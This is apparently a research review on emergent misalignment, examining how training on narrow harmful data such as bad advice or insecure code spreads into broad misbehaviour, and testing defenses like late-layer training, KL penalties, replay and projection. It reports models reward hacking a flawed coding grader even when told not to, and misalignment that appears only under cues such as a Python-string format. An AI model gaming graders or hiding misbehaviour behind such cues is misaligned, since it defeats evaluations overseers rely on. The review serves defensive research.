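Developers have long trained only the last few layers of a network when they wanted to keep what it had already learned. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that other layers sometimes work better. They trained image classifiers one block of layers at a time on a small set of labeled images from a new setting. The first block worked best when the new images were corrupted, a middle block when familiar categories contained new kinds of object, and the last layer when the relation between images and labels had changed. On every dataset, training the best single block gave higher accuracy than training the whole network.

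The best layers to train also differed between two datasets with natural changes. For tissue images from a new hospital, accuracy was 92.5% after training the first three layers and 87.5% after training the last three. For satellite images from other places and times, accuracy was 39.8% after training the first three and 44.9% after training the last three.

Lee and colleagues suggest training only the part of the network whose computations no longer suit the new data. Bad medical advice pairs ordinary questions with new answers, so by this reasoning the late layers are the ones to train. But they tested each model on the same kind of data they fine-tuned it on, so their results don't show how broadly a trained behavior generalizes.

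### Training three layers at a time

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by training only three consecutive layers at a time and freezing the rest of the model. They repeated this at different depths, from the first three layers to the last three, in all five of their models. They fitted a probit line for each group of layers, as they had for whole-model training. Within a model, each group has about the same number of trainable weights, so differences between groups can't come from capacity.

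When the models were trained on bad medical advice and tested on home repair, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last three layers had a lower slope than the first three in all 10 pairs of training and test subjects when the five models were pooled, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. The slope mostly declined steadily with depth, and the decline often looked similar in models with different numbers of layers.

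In Qwen2.5-14B, training the last three layers also gave a lower slope than training the whole model in all 10 pairs. The median drop was 0.28, and every drop was larger than any change in slope from adapter rank or weight decay.

Training only the first three layers can make a behavior spread more than training the whole model. When OLMo-3-7B was trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three. If the out-of-domain rate were 31% at an in-domain rate of 50%, raising the in-domain rate to 84% would raise the out-of-domain rate to 74% with the first three layers, 63% with the whole model and 58% with the last three. But for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on medical advice and tested on cybersecurity, the slope was about 0.77 for both the first three layers and the whole model.

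These results don't fit well with the idea that limited capacity generally pushes training toward broad changes. Three layers have far fewer weights than the whole model, but training only three can raise or lower the slope, depending on which three. For advice data, the location of the trainable weights seems to matter more than their number.

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never shows it, such as number sequences written by another model with the trait, also provides some related evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found stronger transfer of traits when they updated an early layer. This agrees with the depth trend, but transfer here means that the trained model acquires the trait at all, so the result doesn't distinguish how well the model learns a trait from how broadly the trait generalizes.

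### What a lower slope buys

A lower slope doesn't make a model safer at every in-domain rate. The table below uses the slopes for medical advice and home repair and, for illustration only, gives both lines an intercept of $-0.5$.

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, first three layers | Out-of-domain rate, last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
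| 98% | 78% | 59% |

If the intercepts were equal, training the last layers would reduce the spread only once the model shows the behavior more than half the time. But the actual intercepts can differ, and the lines for last-layer training fit less well than those for whole-model training, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 in only 17 of 28 cases. Comparing the rates directly is therefore safer.

Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three. The two runs in a pair used the same settings except for the learning rate, and their rates of unsafe advice on the training subject were within two percentage points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons of out-of-domain rates, training the last three layers gave the lower rate 63.2% of the time, and the median difference was only about 2 points. But many of these models had learned little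 unsafe behavior that could spread. In the 376 comparisons where both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time on the training subject, training the last three layers gave the lower out-of-domain rate 94.4% of the time, by a median of 28 points.

A difference of 28 points matters in practice. It is larger than any gap in the illustrative table, so the lines for the last layers may also have lower intercepts, or the slopes may differ more for other pairs of subjects. The count of 376 comparisons overstates the evidence, though, because each pair of runs contributes up to five comparisons, one per test subject, and about three quarters of the pairs come from Qwen2.5-14B.

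### What it costs

The last layers may be harder to train, but there is no direct measurement of this. Mukherjee and colleagues had 864 runs eligible for pairing on the first three layers and 551 on the last three, and they don't explain the difference. More of the late-layer runs may have produced degenerate text, or there may have been fewer late-layer runs to begin with. The last layers can clearly learn to give unsafe advice, because the 376 comparisons must come from at least 76 pairs in which both models gave it at least half the time. They may need a different learning rate to learn it, since paired models could have different learning rates. A plot of in-domain rate against learning rate for each group of layers would show how much harder the last layers are to train, if at all.

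Training only the last layers to contain a possible harm may also limit generalization that developers want. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Again, the slope fell as they trained deeper layers. The depth trend therefore isn't specific to harmful behavior. It also can't be an artifact of the AI judge, because they scored these answers against reference answers.

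Freezing only the late layers of a model is not enough to keep a behavior narrow. In *BLOCK-EM*, Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on bad financial advice with all 32 layers trainable. When only the first 20 layers were trainable, the rate was 38%.

It is less clear how well late-layer training works as a general defense. As with whole-model training, the tests of unsafe behavior did not cover hostility in ordinary conversation or insecure code. A slope of 0.37 also means that bad advice still spreads to other subjects, though to a lesser extent.

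### Sycophancy and steering

The depth trend didn't appear for sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues found about the same rate of sycophancy out of domain as in domain, whether they trained the first three layers or the last three. They suggest that sycophancy generalizes so easily that the other subjects are in effect part of the training domain.

The form of the sycophancy data could explain this. In the examples given, a user states a mistaken belief and the model agrees with it. If the stated belief is the main cue for the behavior, changing the subject from law to medicine leaves the cue in place. A test where users ask open questions without stating a belief would be further from the training data, and the choice of layers might matter there.

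Mukherjee and colleagues also compared training to activation steering, in which they added the persona direction to the activations of the original Qwen2.5-14B at one layer at a time. Steering worked best at the middle layers and often had little effect at early or late ones. For each layer, they fitted a line to the in-domain and out-of-domain rates at different steering strengths. The slopes were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth.

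The slope was highest near the start of the model and declined from there. This is evidence against a simple explanation of the training results, that a behavior spreads most when training changes the layers where the persona direction has the strongest effect. If that were right, the slope should be highest for the middle layers.

The persona direction could still play a part. A change in the early layers can activate it in the middle layers, but a change in the last three layers can't, because they come after the middle layers. If this were the whole explanation, the slope would stay roughly constant up to the middle layers and then drop, but in Qwen2.5-14B it fell almost steadily from the first layers onward.

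Another possibility is that later layers are better at gating. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so it can't target one subject, but a trained layer can respond differently to different prompts. If later layers represent the subject of a question more distinctly, training them could more easily confine bad advice to medicine. In the gating toy, this corresponds to a longer subject-specific part $m$, which reduces the leak.

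This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it without more fine-tuning. They could measure how similar medical and home-repair prompts are at each layer of the original model, and check whether that similarity predicts the slopes Mukherjee and colleagues already measured. If the prompts are no easier to tell apart in late layers than in early ones, the explanation is probably wrong.

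### Which tokens and layers carry the behavior?

Researchers can also test which parts of a fully trained model its learned behavior depends on. Zhao and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B models trained to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests, each under a particular system prompt. They used activation patching, which replaces some of the trained model's activations with those of the original model on the same input. If the trained behavior becomes less common, it depended on the replaced activations.

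They patched two sets of tokens separately. The first contained the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn. The second contained the assistant-header tokens, which mark the start of the model's answer and are the same under every system prompt.

Behaviors that were more confined to their training prompt depended more on the system-prompt tokens and less on the assistant-header tokens. In the narrow goblin models, for example, patching the system-prompt tokens greatly reduced mentions of goblins, while patching the assistant header had little effect. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins almost everywhere, showed the opposite pattern. For cheating, the assistant header mattered more in most models, but the system prompt became more important as the behavior became narrower.

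Zhao and colleagues interpret the assistant-header tokens as carrying the model's default persona. The results are consistent with this, but they could also have a simpler explanation. A model that mentions goblins only under one system prompt has to use information from that prompt, whereas a model that mentions them everywhere doesn't. We would therefore expect much the same pattern from any behavior that appears only under a particular prompt, whether or not it involves a persona.

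Patching had the largest effects in the middle layers, roughly layers 11 to 19 of 36. In the model trained to cheat under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the assistant header at layer 16 reduced cheating from 72% to 46%. Patching a single early or late layer left the behavior intact.

Training the early or late layers could still have an effect. When only one early layer is patched, the trained layers after it can restore the behavior. Patching shows where a trained model depends on particular activations, but Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments are needed to show what happens when only some layers are trained.

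*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports another patching experiment, on attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer's attention module. It used three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, the study selected the five heads that moved the activations most toward a misaligned direction and replaced their outputs with those of the original model. As a control, it did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

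| Training data | Misaligned answers, unpatched | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22 of 36, and three were selected in all three models. A few heads near the middle of the network seem to matter a lot for misalignment from different kinds of advice. But the test used only nine prompts, and the search covered only heads before layer 23, so it could not have found heads in the last third of the network.

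The adapters covered the feed-forward modules too, and changes there can alter the input to a later attention head. Replacing a head's output removes the effects of both those changes and any change to the head itself, so it also doesn't show that attention weights have to change for a model to become misaligned.

### Attention or feed-forward weights?

There is little evidence on whether training attention or feed-forward weights makes a harmful behavior spread more. The available comparisons measure learning or forgetting.

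Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention alone learned less than adapters on the feed-forward modules alone, even when the number of trainable weights was similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on attention did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward modules, although both had about 250 million trainable weights. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no benefit. A model with attention-only adapters might therefore seem to generalize more narrowly just because it had learned less.

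The most relevant evidence comes from models that take both images and text. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained three such models on five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks. They trained the weights directly, without adapters, and tracked the models' general abilities on eight other benchmarks. Each cell in the table shows the average gain on the skill being trained, then the change on the other benchmarks, both in percentage points.

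| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Feed-forward | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| Feed-forward, with its output matrix frozen | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |
| Attention | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |

Training attention alone preserved general abilities best in all three models, though it usually taught the new skills less well. Less learning can't explain the whole difference. In Qwen2.5-VL, training attention produced a gain only 1.6 points smaller than training the feed-forward modules did, but the results on other benchmarks differed by 11.5 points. Freezing the feed-forward output matrix, which writes the module's results back into the model's activations, also prevented most of the forgetting in LLaVA-OneVision while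 barely reducing learning.

Part of this forgetting was a trained behavior spreading to the wrong task. After Zhu and colleagues trained the feed-forward modules on counting, the model began to write counts as image captions, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". Training attention on the same data taught the model to count without this side effect. Across methods and training steps, models that gave more probability to number words in captions tended to do worse on the other benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

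This is a reason to test attention-only training on harmful data, but the method may not stop harmful advice from spreading to new subjects. Answering in numbers is a change in output format, which freezing the weights that write to the output could plausibly suppress. Bad advice on a new subject doesn't depend on a particular format, and the patching results suggest that attention heads can contribute a lot to it.

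*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests that which weights are trained can matter even within attention. It studies simplified attention models that can learn a task from examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, preserved this ability on an unfamiliar task better than fine-tuning all the parameters did. This result again concerns an ability the model already had, so it is weak evidence of how far a newly learned harmful behavior would spread.

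## Can penalties or added ordinary data keep a behavior narrow?

Mixing ordinary examples into the training data can keep a harmful behavior out of most other settings without weakening it in the setting where it was trained. A penalty on changes in the model's answers can do the same if it covers prompts from outside the training context. Penalties on the weights have not had this effect so far. But the behavior can still be broad within its training context. For example, a model may answer everyday questions well but become hostile when the same questions contain a reminder of the training data.

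### Penalties on the weights

Mukherjee and colleagues found that weight decay had little effect on how broadly the trained behavior generalized. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice with six decay coefficients from 0 to 0.1, and fitted a probit line for each coefficient on each of five other subjects. Within each subject, the slopes for different coefficients differed by at most 0.13.

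The weight decay was too weak to test this well. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the largest coefficient shrinks each weight by about 0.013% over the 128 steps of the baseline run, and even a learning rate a hundred times higher would shrink it by only about 1%. Most of the variation in slope is therefore probably noise. In the comparison of adapter ranks, the slopes were again within 0.13 of those for full fine-tuning, a difference that can apparently arise without any real change in breadth.

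Drake and Eberstadt used a more direct penalty, known as L2-SP, on the squared distance from the starting weights, $\lambda|\theta-\theta_0|^2$. In their runs on insecure code, broad misalignment stayed close to zero at every penalty strength. Meanwhile, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, and the share of coherent answers rose from 59% to 99%.

These runs can't show whether the penalty prevents a behavior from spreading, because the behavior hardly spread without it. Drake and Eberstadt were testing the opposite idea, that a smaller update would force the model to rely on the misaligned persona, and they say their test works only in that direction. Misalignment rose slightly, from 0.12% without the penalty to 1.12% with the strongest penalty, but this is weak evidence for their idea. The same model scored 1.00% after training on sound medical advice, so a rate near 1% may be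 normal for a model that answers in coherent prose.

It is also unclear how much of the narrow skill the penalty removed. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code scored almost the same on the measure of insecure code, so part of the fall to zero may have happened only because the model wrote less code.

A better test would use full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which made about 22% of the same model's answers misaligned. It would compare penalized runs with unpenalized runs that use lower learning rates and give bad medical advice equally often. The toy gating model predicts no benefit from the penalty. Its weights start at zero, so L2-SP is the same as weight decay and shrinks the medical effect and the leak outside medicine by the same factor.

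### A penalty on behavior in another context

Supervised fine-tuning under one system prompt places no value on what the model does under any other. Zhao and colleagues fill this gap with a second term in the loss. They minimize

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q_\theta)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss under the training prompt. The second term compares answers to a question $x$ under a separate reference prompt: $q_\theta$ is the distribution of answers from the model in training, and $q_0$ is that of a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. Their reference is the model's default format with no added system prompt. The second term is zero as long as the model answers there as it did before, so a model that shows the new behavior only under the training prompt can satisfy both terms.

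Writing out the divergence shows how ordinary data can replace the penalty:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_0}\big[\log q_0(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_0}\big[\log q_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\theta$. Minimizing the rest is supervised fine-tuning on answers that the original model wrote under the reference prompt, which Zhao and colleagues call replay. Replay has the same gradient as the penalty on average, with some sampling noise.

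The experiments tested both methods on two behaviors, mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. Training used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which behaviors usually spread widely. Each table cell gives the behavior's rate under that prompt, then its average rate under the other test prompts.

| Model and behavior | No penalty | KL penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% | 62.7% / 4.0% |
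| Qwen3-4B, cheating | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% | 85.1% / 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% | 64.7% / 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% | 86.7% / 25.0% |

Weaker learning of the behavior can't explain these results, because its rates under the training prompt stayed about the same or rose. The penalty covered only one reference prompt but reduced the behavior under a varied set of other prompts. This change in breadth is much larger than any researchers have found by varying the learning rate or, in models trained on medical advice, the adapter rank.

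The toy gating model suggests that the choice of prompts matters more than the form of the penalty. For small changes, a KL penalty grows roughly with the square of the change in behavior. If a penalty of weight $w$ applies to the medical training prompts themselves, the medical effect becomes $1/(1+w)$ and the leak $0.9/(1+w)$, so the trained behavior gets weaker without becoming narrower. If the penalty instead applies to prompts that contain only the shared part, it is zero for the gated solution at any $w$.

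Zhao and colleagues' penalty makes the model distinguish between system prompts, but it doesn't confine the behavior to the subject of the training data. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with an arbitrary cue in the system prompt, then asked it questions unrelated to finance. Averaged over four kinds of cue, the penalty reduced misaligned answers from about 41% to 3% when the cue was absent. When the cue was present, the rate was 61% without the penalty and 63% with it, so the behavior still spread beyond finance.

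### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. Developers often add a KL term here already, but they normally apply it to the training prompts. Zhao and colleagues again apply theirs under the default prompt, but they give it a weight $w$ and reverse its direction:

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,q_0)\big].$$

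They compute it on answers from the model being trained. The reversed form penalizes that model especially heavily when it starts giving answers that the original model almost never gave, such as a newly found exploit.

They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that let the model earn full marks without solving the problem. They then measured accuracy and reward hacking (exploiting the flaw with a wrong solution) under the training prompt and three others. The table shows averages over the four prompts.

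| Training | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Standard KL penalty | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

Without a penalty, the model exploited the grader in 54% of its answers even when prompted not to. Both penalties stopped this, but the standard one also removed most of the gain in accuracy.

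The difference in accuracy is less certain than the difference in hacking. Accuracy figures for the two penalties have standard deviations of about 1 to 4 points, similar to the gap between the penalties. The default-prompt penalty did better under all four prompts, but all four tests used the same trained models. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that 0.01 was enough for their own penalty and that larger weights mainly lowered accuracy. A weaker standard penalty might likewise have stopped the hacking with less loss of accuracy.

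Hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, where supervised fine-tuning with the penalty had left cheating intact. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because demonstrations teach the behavior directly, while reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only after the model has happened to find it. A penalty that makes exploits rare everywhere may keep the model from ever finding them. If so, the penalty prevented the model from learning the behavior, rather than keeping a learned behavior narrow.

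### What defenses cost in learning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models want to stop harmful behavior from spreading without making legitimate tasks harder to learn. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several defenses in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with rank-32 adapters on insecure code and on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They tested each model on questions from its training subject and on the usual eight general questions, each in three formats.

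The table gives rates of misaligned answers for the 7-billion-parameter model. The added ordinary data amounts to 5% of the training set.

| Defense | Medical advice, in domain | Medical advice, general | Insecure code, in domain | Insecure code, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 19.8% | 51.6% | 4.0% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 35.8% | 1.6% | 25.7% | 0.4% |
| Penalty on activations | 51.3% | 20.2% | 53.0% | 3.6% |
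| Random ordinary data | 52.0% | 4.4% | 51.7% | 0.6% |
| Selected ordinary data | 52.4% | 1.5% | 52.8% | 0.3% |

The penalty on activations grows with the squared distance between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. It had almost no effect, and Kaczér and colleagues found that making it a hundred times stronger changed little, even in the training domain. The penalty was probably never strong enough to constrain the model, so this is weak evidence against penalizing activations.

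Kaczér and colleagues computed their KL penalty on the harmful training data. The gating toy model predicts that such a penalty only weakens learning, but in the medical results it may also have narrowed the behavior. As a share of coherent answers, the in-domain rate fell from 76% to 37% and the general rate from 22% to 1.6%. If the generalization slope were 0.6, the same loss of learning would have left the general rate at about 8%. The slope for this combination of data and questions is unknown, but a few unpenalized runs at lower learning rates would help to establish it.

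Adding ordinary data gave a clearer result. With selected examples added, the model showed the harmful behavior in 77% of coherent answers in-domain and 1.7% on general questions. It had learned the behavior as well as before, so weaker learning can't explain the low general rate. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern held on all four datasets.

To see how much the defenses hinder legitimate training, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on three tasks. The first was arithmetic with redefined symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. The second was answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The third was school mathematics, taught with reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the range in the first column covers three ways of redefining the symbols.

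| Training | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 0% | 66% |
| No defense | 30–38% | 42% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 0–1% | 45% | 88% |
| Random ordinary data | 29–38% | 41% | 91% |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the new arithmetic, but it didn't hurt its Faroese. The original model has a confident answer to $4+2$, and the task requires a different one. In Faroese, it had no such established behavior to change. A penalty on the training data probably interferes most with learning when the task contradicts what the model already does, as harmful advice does in a model with safety training.

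Such a complete failure is still surprising for a penalty coefficient of 0.1. If the original model gives the new answer almost no probability, the forward form that Zhao and colleagues used in supervised fine-tuning balances the training loss when the fine-tuned model gives that answer a probability of $1/(1+0.1)$, or about 0.91. The penalty may have been stronger than its coefficient suggests, for example if the software summed it over tokens but averaged the training loss. So equal coefficients in two papers don't necessarily mean equally strong penalties.

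In school mathematics, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 lowered the score by about 3 points. With a coefficient of 1.0, the score fell to 61%, which is lower than before training. Models trained with added ordinary data scored between 89% and 94%, depending on the amount. On these tasks, adding ordinary data lowered scores less than the KL penalty did, though it required processing extra examples.

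### Which ordinary data, and how much?

Kaczér and colleagues selected examples by asking which ones a misaligned model predicts badly. They had an aligned model and several misaligned ones assign a probability to each ordinary answer, and scored it by

$$s = \frac{\overline{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token, the bar denotes an average over the misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means that strengthening the misaligned persona would make the answer much less likely. Training on such answers should therefore discourage the model from using that persona. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, so the method doesn't require knowing the harmful data in advance.

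Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent, so the final version leaves them out. Its advantage over a random sample is less clear in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. With 5% added data, selection lowered the general rate from 11.3% to 7.9% for medical advice, but raised it slightly for legal and security advice. At 50%, the selected data did better on all four datasets.

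Adding randomly chosen answers from other sources often made the 7-billion-parameter model's responses less coherent, especially when many were added. Coherence held up better when the added answers came from the original model responding to the same kind of prompts. This fits with the success of replay in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, since a model's own answers teach it no new style.

The amount of ordinary data needed depends greatly on the harmful data. The table shows the general misalignment rate in Qwen2.5-32B when Kaczér and colleagues added the original model's answers to the training data.

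| Added data | Insecure code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 35.4% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

One percent, or about 54 examples, was enough to remove nearly all the measured misalignment from insecure code, while medical advice needed about 20 times as much for a comparable reduction. In-domain rates stayed between 55% and 57% for code and between 59% and 64% for medical advice.

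This matches Wang and colleagues' results with mixed data in GPT-4o, where code also needed a much larger share of harmful answers than health advice did. They mixed in correct answers from the same subject as the harmful ones, which reduced the share of bad answers within that subject. Ordinary conversations instead train the model to behave normally outside that subject. Kaczér and colleagues found that general data worked better than the same-subject data had for Wang and colleagues, although the models and procedures also differed.

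### Misalignment near the training data

If ordinary conversations teach a model when to behave normally, the model may still misbehave on prompts that don't resemble them. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat in several proportions. They asked the eight general questions twice, once in plain form and once with a system prompt that told the model to put its answer in a Python string.

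| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Making ordinary chat 10% of the training data was enough to make GPT-4o look almost perfectly aligned on the plain questions. In the Python format, about a quarter of its answers were misaligned, and cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data barely changed that. Some misalignment remained there even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

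Standard tests don't distinguish a model that misbehaves only on the trained task from one that misbehaves more broadly but only in certain contexts. Developers want the first kind, which would write insecure code and otherwise behave normally. Dubiński and colleagues' models were the second kind. They behaved normally in most contexts, but gave misaligned answers to questions about wishes, money and gender roles when the prompt contained anything resembling code. Both kinds of model get nearly perfect scores on questions without code-like cues. The tests by Kaczér and colleagues could also have missed this kind of misalignment, unless one of their three question formats happened to contain the right cue.

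More ordinary data doesn't always help in these contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment on single questions in the Python format sometimes peaked at an intermediate mixture. On the question about the model's one wish, GPT-4o became more misaligned over part of the range as the share of insecure code fell. This is unlikely to be noise, because they trained six models at each of three key mixtures and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. One possible reason is that ordinary examples sharpen the contrast between the two contexts, which helps the model learn the cue.

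The same thing happened when the harmful and ordinary examples had the same format. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes in which the fish dishes contained something poisonous and the other dishes were safe. When trained on a mix with 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions and did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. Misaligned answers returned for some questions that mentioned the sea, at a rate of 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% for one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

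These rates are much lower than those for code in the Python format, but they show that a trained behavior can extend to topics only loosely related to the training context, such as a fishing trip, which is neither a recipe nor a meal. The training data included no safe conversations about the sea, so nothing in it trained the model to keep the behavior narrower.

This also casts doubt on one of the original control experiments, in which Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on examples where users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and got the same result with plain questions, but 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the questions were worded as requests for class materials. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero. Stating a legitimate purpose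 in the training data may therefore limit when a model gives misaligned answers without fully preventing them.

Ordinary data that covers the cue might prevent the problem. For example, a developer could include harmless answers in Python strings, so that the format alone no longer predicts harm. The gating toy supports this, since contrasting examples remove the leak to a feature only if they contain that feature. Tests of such a model would need cues the developer hadn't thought to include, because success on familiar cues would show only that the model had learned the new examples.

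### Does the order of training matter?

Ordinary data seems to work differently when it comes after the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. The misalignment rate fell to about 0.1% on the plain questions. It was still higher in the Python format, at 0.41%, but far below the 22% or more they found after mixed training. Two of the eight questions accounted for most of the remaining misalignment.

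The toy model behaves the same way. If harmful and ordinary prompts are mixed, training reaches the gated solution $a=m$, which has the full effect of 1 on medical prompts. If the harmful prompts come first, training reaches $(c+m)/10$. Ordinary prompts, which contain only $c$, then remove the shared part and leave $m/10$, which has an effect of only 0.1 on medical prompts. The effect is smaller in sequential training because the second stage has no harmful examples to keep rebuilding the behavior on medical prompts, as they do in mixed training.

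Later training on ordinary data is therefore better for removing a behavior than for keeping it narrow. Removal may be what a developer wants after finding harmful examples in the data, but a developer who needs the behavior, such as a company with a legitimate specialized task, may lose much of it. Measuring how often the realigned GPT-4o still writes insecure code would show how large this loss is.

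Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training can also keep a context from confining a behavior. They taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under a distinctive system prompt, and goblins almost never appeared under other prompts (0.4%). When the model had already learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46% to 68%. Training on goblins first also made sycophancy, an unrelated behavior, spread more widely.

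### Does a narrow solution last without the penalty?

The available evidence suggests that a penalty may not keep a behavior narrow. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a small amount of further training without the penalty made the misalignment general again.

This fits the argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is more stable, but another possible explanation is that the penalized model hadn't finished learning the task. In the gating toy, suppose the penalty has produced a purely gated solution with a medical effect of 0.8. When training continues without the penalty, the remaining 0.2 comes from an update along $c+m$, and the leak rises from zero to 0.18. The model keeps the narrow solution and learns the rest of the task in the usual broad way, which causes the leak.

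Further training would not change a fully trained gated solution in the toy model, because its loss and gradient are both zero. But a language model's loss always falls slightly as the trained answer becomes more probable, so its gradient never quite reaches zero. If further updates mostly change the shared part, the leak will slowly return, even in a model that already gives bad medical advice nearly every time. How soon the leak becomes noticeable depends on how much loss is left.

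These explanations make different predictions. If the behavior spreads again only while the in-domain rate is still rising, the penalty had kept the model from learning part of the task. If it spreads while the in-domain rate and the training loss barely change, the narrow solution itself is unstable, which would support Soligo and colleagues' argument much more strongly.

The models that Zhao and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tests would be good for testing whether a behavior stays narrow after the KL penalty is removed. With the penalty, Qwen3-4B cheated 74% of the time under its training prompt, slightly more than without it, so incomplete learning is less likely to confuse the result. Researchers could remove the penalty, continue training on the same data, and record cheating under the other prompts every few steps. They should also continue training some copies on harmless data,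 because a customer who fine-tunes a finished model will usually have a different task in mind, and the behavior would have to stay narrow through that training too.

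## What happens when training is blocked from using the broad direction?

If training spreads a behavior by strengthening a broad direction that the model already has, blocking that direction during training should reduce the spread and preserve the narrow skill. Blocking the direction is a better test than measuring how far a model moved along it, because that movement could accompany misalignment without causing it. The prediction roughly holds for models trained on insecure code. For models trained on bad advice, blocking the direction can also remove the trained behavior, and pushing a model away from the direction has made misalignment worse.

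### How projection works

The simplest way to block a direction is to project it out of the activations. On every forward pass during training, at chosen layers, the researchers replace the activations $h$ with

$$h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the persona direction scaled to length 1. This sets the persona component to zero and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. Nothing that earlier layers write along $\hat v$ can then affect the loss through those layers, so the gradient doesn't push them to write more of it. After training, the researchers can turn the projection off and test the model as usual.

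In the gating toy, projecting out the shared part $c$ leaves only $m$ in each medical prompt. Training then reaches $a=m$, which has the full effect on medical prompts and no leak, but it gets there more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes 1% of the remaining error instead of 10%, so after seven steps the medical effect is 0.07 instead of 0.52. A short run with the projection could look narrow only because the model has learned less, so the in-domain rate is as important here as in comparisons of learning rates.

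*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* projected a set of persona directions out of the weight gradient while training Qwen2.5-14B on bad advice. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. Later layers can probably turn a change in some other direction into a change along the persona directions, even when the weights are blocked from writing along them directly. Projecting the persona directions out of the activations instead removes that component at the chosen layers, however it arose.

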